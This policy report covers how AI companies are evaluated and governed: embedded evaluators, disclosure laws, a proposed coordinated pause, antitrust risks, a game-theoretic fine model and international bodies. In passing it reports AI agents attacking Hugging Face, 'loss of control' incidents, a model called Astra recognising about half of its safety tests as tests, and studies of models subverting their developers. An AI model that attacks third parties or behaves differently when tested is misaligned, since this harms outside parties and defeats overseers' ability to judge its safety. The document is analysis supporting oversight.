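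Anthropic has given the most extensive access so far. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

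OpenAI announced a pilot in November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each studying a different subject. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether any tried to during internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can decide for itself how to search for dangerous behaviour there, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

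The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models | Information it considers sensitive for security or commercial reasons, or technically hard to provide |
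| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat evaluators like colleagues | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence behind them |

Apollo's terms give it far less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

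Apollo can also publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning, for instance, and no document proved it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined, which is a useful safeguard, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

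These arrangements let an evaluator compare a company's public claims with its training records, internal monitoring and accounts from staff. Readers must still trust that the company has not kept the most important records elsewhere and that any redactions are justified. In OpenAI's case, they must also trust that the agreed models and periods are the right ones to examine.

Some of Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. If no review appears, outsiders can't tell whether SecureBio is still working on it or Anthropic refused approval.

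Evaluation also does not oblige a company to change its plans. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its safety tests when deciding whether to release a model, which may provide some evidence on this.

### Are the evaluators tied to the companies?

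Critics have accused METR of being too close to Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence.

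METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That addresses concerns about payment, but not about friendships and shared beliefs. METR's critical report on the Hugging Face attack does not settle whether it is independent of Anthropic either, because the report was about one of Anthropic's competitors. A better test will be what METR publishes about Anthropic and whether it disputes any redactions.

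Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid because few people can do this work and many of them learned it at the companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI's rival Anthropic bought a small stake in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators.

The criticism is stronger when applied to Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic chose as an evaluator in September. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that month saying that, at minimum, independent evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. In December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell services based on Claude, Anthropic's model, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff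 to use it.

Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's evaluation work directly. The American Conservative puts the payment at $1 billion over five years, but The Straits Times reports that each company expects to invest at least that much. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Pooling would help, especially if the fund's managers also chose the evaluators. Companies currently choose them, so an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back.

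Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can demand documents and penalise the bank, and the bank can't dismiss them.

### Testing by governments

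Government institutes also test some models before release. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes did this for OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under voluntary agreements. Government testers don't depend on the companies for their salaries, and some can use classified knowledge, which non-profits usually can't, to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

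Such tests show what a particular model can do under particular conditions. The testers still have to trust that the company will release the same version with the same safeguards, and they may learn little about how the model behaved during training. The UN panel found in July 2026 that government experts still receive mainly the test data that developers choose to share.

The public has to trust the government as well. A state that wants its companies to win a technological race may prefer not to embarrass them. In 2025 the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It may be no less rigorous than before, but Chinese and American officials would still have little reason to trust the other country's institute.

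### What can the law force companies to disclose?

A legal duty is useful because a company can't withdraw it after an awkward finding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and get access to the models for its own tests.

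These laws let officials check whether a company has a plan and has reported the incidents it knows about, but they are less effective for checking whether the plan is good. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European and Californian rules call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. Under the European code of practice, companies should use "state of the art" methods, but experts have not agreed on what those are. Two companies could therefore both comply while reporting very different levels of risk for similar models.

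Officials also don't share everything they learn with scientists. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, asked for an international body to keep a registry of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. In their letter, described in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. The Act may give Europe the legal powers it needs, but a confidential report to Brussels would not help the UN panel.

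Assessors could learn much more from a registry. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The courts have not tested that claim. If it is even roughly right, the UN panel did not know about most of the other incidents when it wrote its September brief on the attack.

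The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei has himself called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Such a law would help an assessment body most by giving evaluators the right to see the evidence and publish their findings. Companies would still need to protect some secrets, but a regulator rather than the company could decide which redactions were justified.

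## Could AI developers pause as the biologists did?

AI companies delayed or suspended some of their own work several times in 2026, but they have not agreed on a joint pause. In 1974 the biologists needed only a published letter to start theirs. Competing companies that agreed to pause would give up far more money than the biologists did, and their customers could sue them over the agreement.

### From principles to "pacing"

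In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met. They adopted the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of people later signed, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict controls. Unlike the Berg letter, the principles did not name any work that should stop, so a company could sign them without changing what it did.

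The institute's next appeal was more specific. In a letter published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. Musk and Bengio signed. No leading developer stopped, governments did not intervene, and Musk started his own AI company that year. Most signatories had no say over the training they wanted to halt, whereas Berg and his colleagues ran laboratories that could have done the experiments they gave up.

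Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said AI companies, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. The following month, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They had the same difficulty as the 2023 signatories, because employees don't decide which models their company trains.

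In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, the head of a leading developer proposed slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). The plan would begin with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would eventually try to coordinate with China. Training would not halt, but companies would take long enough to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

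Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. It is reasonable to ask what a pause would be for, and the biologists had a good answer: they used theirs to plan containment. But a pause in 2023 could also have given governments time to write laws and train inspectors, and they still had few of either when Amodei wrote.

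Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. President Trump, by contrast, called fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's leadership dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China had some grounds for this view, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on the chips it could buy.

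### Pauses that one company imposed on itself

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It also stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks when it found that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this expensive decision admirable. She adds that OpenAI then released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of the tests as tests.

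Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security was not good enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work, and that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

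Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay gives up almost half of a three-month lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one competitor did not slow its releases to match.

These pauses differ from the one in 1974 because each company decided alone when to stop and can decide alone when to resume. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company chose to wait or wasn't ready, since one that needed six more weeks anyway could describe the delay as caution. A company that pauses alone also cannot protect the public from a rival's model. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. That policy is sensible for a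 single company, but if every company had it, the least careful one could lead all the others to relax their requirements.

Rodriguez expects that a company that stops first will fall further behind in the future than it would now. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If its competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies might make several months' progress during that month.

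### Does it help that there are so few developers?

An agreement on AI would need very few signatures at first, whereas the biologists had to persuade laboratories all over the world. A few phone calls could reach most of the people who decide how fast frontier AI advances. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them. Their chief executives know each other, follow each other's releases closely and would both suffer from the public reaction to a disaster. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

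But two of Matthan's five conditions for a pause, no commercial money and no competition between states, do not hold. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest such sale in history. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic had been talking to investors about a market worth $30 trillion, and that it was ahead of its competitors while asking everyone to slow down. Investors who paid for that growth will not want to lose it to a competitor. They might mind an agreed pause less, since every company would save on training and none would lose customers. That makes agreement easier to reach, but it also worries competition lawyers.

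State rivalry is a harder problem. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in response to the September essay. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The model includes the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Making the laggard fear a catastrophe more ends Subversion in the model, but cutting its supply of chips does not. If that is right, American officials could do more for a joint pause by sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing than by tightening export controls. But a four-parameter model can't settle the matter, and a larger lead might still make the United States more willing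 to wait.

Models with downloadable weights are a further difficulty, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published, and anyone with enough chips can go on improving the model during a pause. The frontier companies would then be holding back while others caught up. Some of those others train their models on the leading models' answers, a method called distillation, so a pause at the frontier would slow them a little too, but it would not stop them.

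### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or simply to limit output as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by showing good effects. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could regard a joint slowdown as a limit on output. Companies that paid for safety research together but set their own timetables would face much less legal risk.

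Good motives may not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members before the Supreme Court, arguing that cheap engineering might lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not substitute their own view that competition was unsafe.

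On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they want an injunction and three times their losses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The complaint quotes Amodei saying that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, Altman saying two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane confirming that the companies were already working together. The plaintiffs call this an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

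The plaintiffs will still have to prove an agreement. Companies that independently make the same choice do not violate section 1, and a chief executive can praise a rival's essay without promising anything. Google's releases that autumn also do not fit the allegation well. But the suit may discourage the companies even if it fails, because their lawyers now know that a friendly post can be used as evidence.

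American officials have mostly said the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that big companies would use both to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division before him, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

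Mondaq, a legal publisher, compares some cooperation between AI developers to sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which companies can do without much legal risk under a 2014 policy. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how someone tricked a model into writing malicious code, both can fix the flaw and go on competing. But if they agree to wait three months before their next releases, they are jointly deciding something that competitors are supposed to decide separately. A conversation about the flaw could easily turn into one about release dates.

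Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the department has reportedly considered new guidance. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One contributor doubted that the agencies should weigh safety against competition, because this is outside their expertise. Guidance also would not bind private plaintiffs like the four in California.

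Others doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a familiar tactic in which Anthropic accepts a burden, then asks the government to put the same burden on its rivals. It says Amodei is playing both parts in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers and preachers who both gained from bans on selling alcohol.

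The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Expensive audits for every developer would favour big companies, but a speed limit that applied only to the most advanced models would hold the leaders back while smaller companies caught up. An antitrust exemption is more suspect than either, since it would let the leaders choose the limit. Congress could avoid most of the legal problem by setting the limit in a law, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American courts also generally allow competitors to lobby together for such a law.

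### The White House Accord

The companies got a voluntary agreement instead of a law. On 29 September, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). According to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry*, advanced laboratories are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. Trump called the accord "almost a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

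The accord does not require anyone to slow down, and it has no formal enforcement mechanism. About a week after the ceremony, the White House did not directly answer when reporters asked how it would monitor the companies. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, said the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

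David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that companies can pressure internal teams and the evaluators they hire. That same week, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and that fear was holding back safety work. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge who is right, which is a good reason not to rely on internal teams alone.

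Signing did not give the companies immunity. Soon after the ceremony, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers. Trump then appointed Ferguson, who leads the FTC, to a "Super Intelligence Force" meant to keep the United States dominant in AI. Holding both jobs may make it awkward for him to penalise the companies on which that dominance depends.

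### How large would the penalty have to be?

Unlike most of the biologists, AI companies do not depend on public grants, so someone would have to penalize racing in another way. In the two-developer game described earlier, the penalty for racing was certain. If a racer instead has a probability *p* of being caught and fined *F*, it loses *pF* on average.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 − *pF* |
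| **A races** | A gets 4 − *pF*, B gets 0 | A gets 2 − *pF*, B gets 2 − *pF* |

The average loss, *pF*, replaces the certain penalty, so the same thresholds apply. A joint pause is stable when *pF* is greater than 1. When *pF* is greater than 2, pausing is each developer's best choice whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

Whether a fine of 5 deters developers from racing depends on the chance of detection. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected loss is 0.5 and both developers race. At 30 per cent it is 1.5, and a pause can hold if each believes the other will keep to it. At 50 per cent it is 2.5, and both pause whatever they expect the other to do.

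Inspectors may also fine honest developers by mistake. If this happens with probability *q*, an honest developer gets 3 − *qF* in a joint pause, and the first condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1. A large fine is useless if inspectors can't tell racers from honest developers. This is a danger for AI because a data centre training a new model can look from outside like one running an existing model for customers.

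Deterring a company from breaking a pause could require an enormous fine. If breaking it would earn the company an extra $20 billion and the chance of being caught were one in four, the fine would have to exceed $80 billion, about as much as Anthropic raised in its share sale. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither law limits the pace of development. A fine might also come too late if the company had already gained a decisive lead. An order that keeps the model off the market would work better, since it takes away what the company hoped to gain.

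The fine must also apply to both players. If an American law made *pF* equal to 2.5 for A, while B was a Chinese company that faced no fine, A would pause and B would race. A would get 0 and B would get 4, which is the outcome American officials say they fear.

### Who could impose it?

| | Whom it could reach | What a racer could lose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American federal law | Developers in the United States | Money, or permission to release a model | An outline by Amodei; no federal limit on pace |
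| Chip supply | Anyone who needs many advanced chips | The means to train large models | Export controls aimed at China; further bills proposed |
| The body in the scientists' October letter | Developers in countries that take part | Its reputation, once incidents become public | A proposal |
| The Bridgetown framework | Countries that choose to use it | Nothing so far | A call for governments to begin talks |

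### National law

In his second essay, Amodei called for American legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators, compulsory testing and the power to block dangerous models. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules than any federal law, and companies that comply would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

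The part closest to a moratorium is a waiting period. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If each model took 60 days to build its successor, there could be about six generations a year without a wait. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take 150 days, so there would be two or three a year.

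The rule would matter more as AI development sped up. If each successor took five days to build, there could be 73 generations a year without the wait, but fewer than four with it. However, older models could continue their research while the new one waited, and officials would have to decide when an updated model counted as new. Embedded evaluators would help because they could check a company's records to see which model had done the work.

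thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the outline but doubts that it has enough teeth, because a company that wants to evade a reporting rule can write one document for the regulator and follow another. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has the opposite worry. He says Amodei gives no thought to controlling the officials who could shut AI down, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

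The government already has some power to impose a heavy burden on a developer within days. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. This gives Le Pogam's objection some force, since the public could not judge whether the department's reasons were good.

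Federal contracts are the nearest equivalent to the biologists' grants. Anthropic engineers have worked with the National Security Agency, and the government could refuse to buy from developers that broke a safety rule. But these companies earn much more from private customers, so losing a contract would hurt them less than losing a grant hurt a university laboratory. A law would be stronger, but Congress seems unlikely to pass a strict one soon under a president who has said the only guardrail AI needs is a smart president.

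### Control of chips

A government could limit how much computing power anyone uses to train one model and raise the limit slowly. Chips are easier to monitor than research because a frontier model needs a vast number of them in large data centres. American and Soviet negotiators also restricted what they could monitor in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where outsiders could not reliably detect them.

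Rodriguez compares a limit on computing to a limit on a car's fuel, which stops working when engineers build a more efficient engine. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones after reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, developers under a fixed limit could double their effective computing power every year, and officials would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent that.

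Today's chip controls also have a different purpose. The United States restricts sales to China to stay ahead, and Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls. Neither the controls nor the bills restrain American developers. To take the NIH's place, governments would have to deny chips to any company that broke the rules, wherever it was based.

The chip makers would probably resist. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes how Nvidia's chief executive lobbied against export limits and won permission to resume selling one type of chip to China, in exchange for giving the American government 15 per cent of the revenue. Unlike the NIH, which made no profit from the experiments it funded, Nvidia earns more when developers race, and under that arrangement the government also collected a share.

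### An international body

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called for international "red lines" on AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed but their chief executives did not. The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments. With less than a month to go, governments have not agreed on any enforceable ones.

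The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026 was narrower. Besides the registry of incidents, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the other signatories wanted the proposed body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to the news agency Report, they also wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. This is close to what the biologists did in 1975, when they matched containment to the estimated danger and expected to relax it later. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to poor engineering, but better containment would be a sensible response to that too.

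A standards body of this kind could raise *p* by making incidents easier to discover. It could impose *F* only if governments gave it that power. Otherwise, governments would have to agree to punish violations themselves.

The summit in Bridgetown on 23 November did not get that far. Guterres wants a framework with independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents, but does not want to impose one set of rules on every country. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to try to meet the one-year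 deadline he set.

Smaller countries have practical reasons to want more. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should require an off switch as a condition of buying any AI system.

Emmanuel Macron proposed something similar on a larger scale. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he said in a message to the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. The Montreal Protocol used trade in much the same way. Governments could do this without US or Chinese consent, but they would need to represent enough customers that a developer would not want to lose them, and they would have to refuse a popular product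 when its maker broke the rules.
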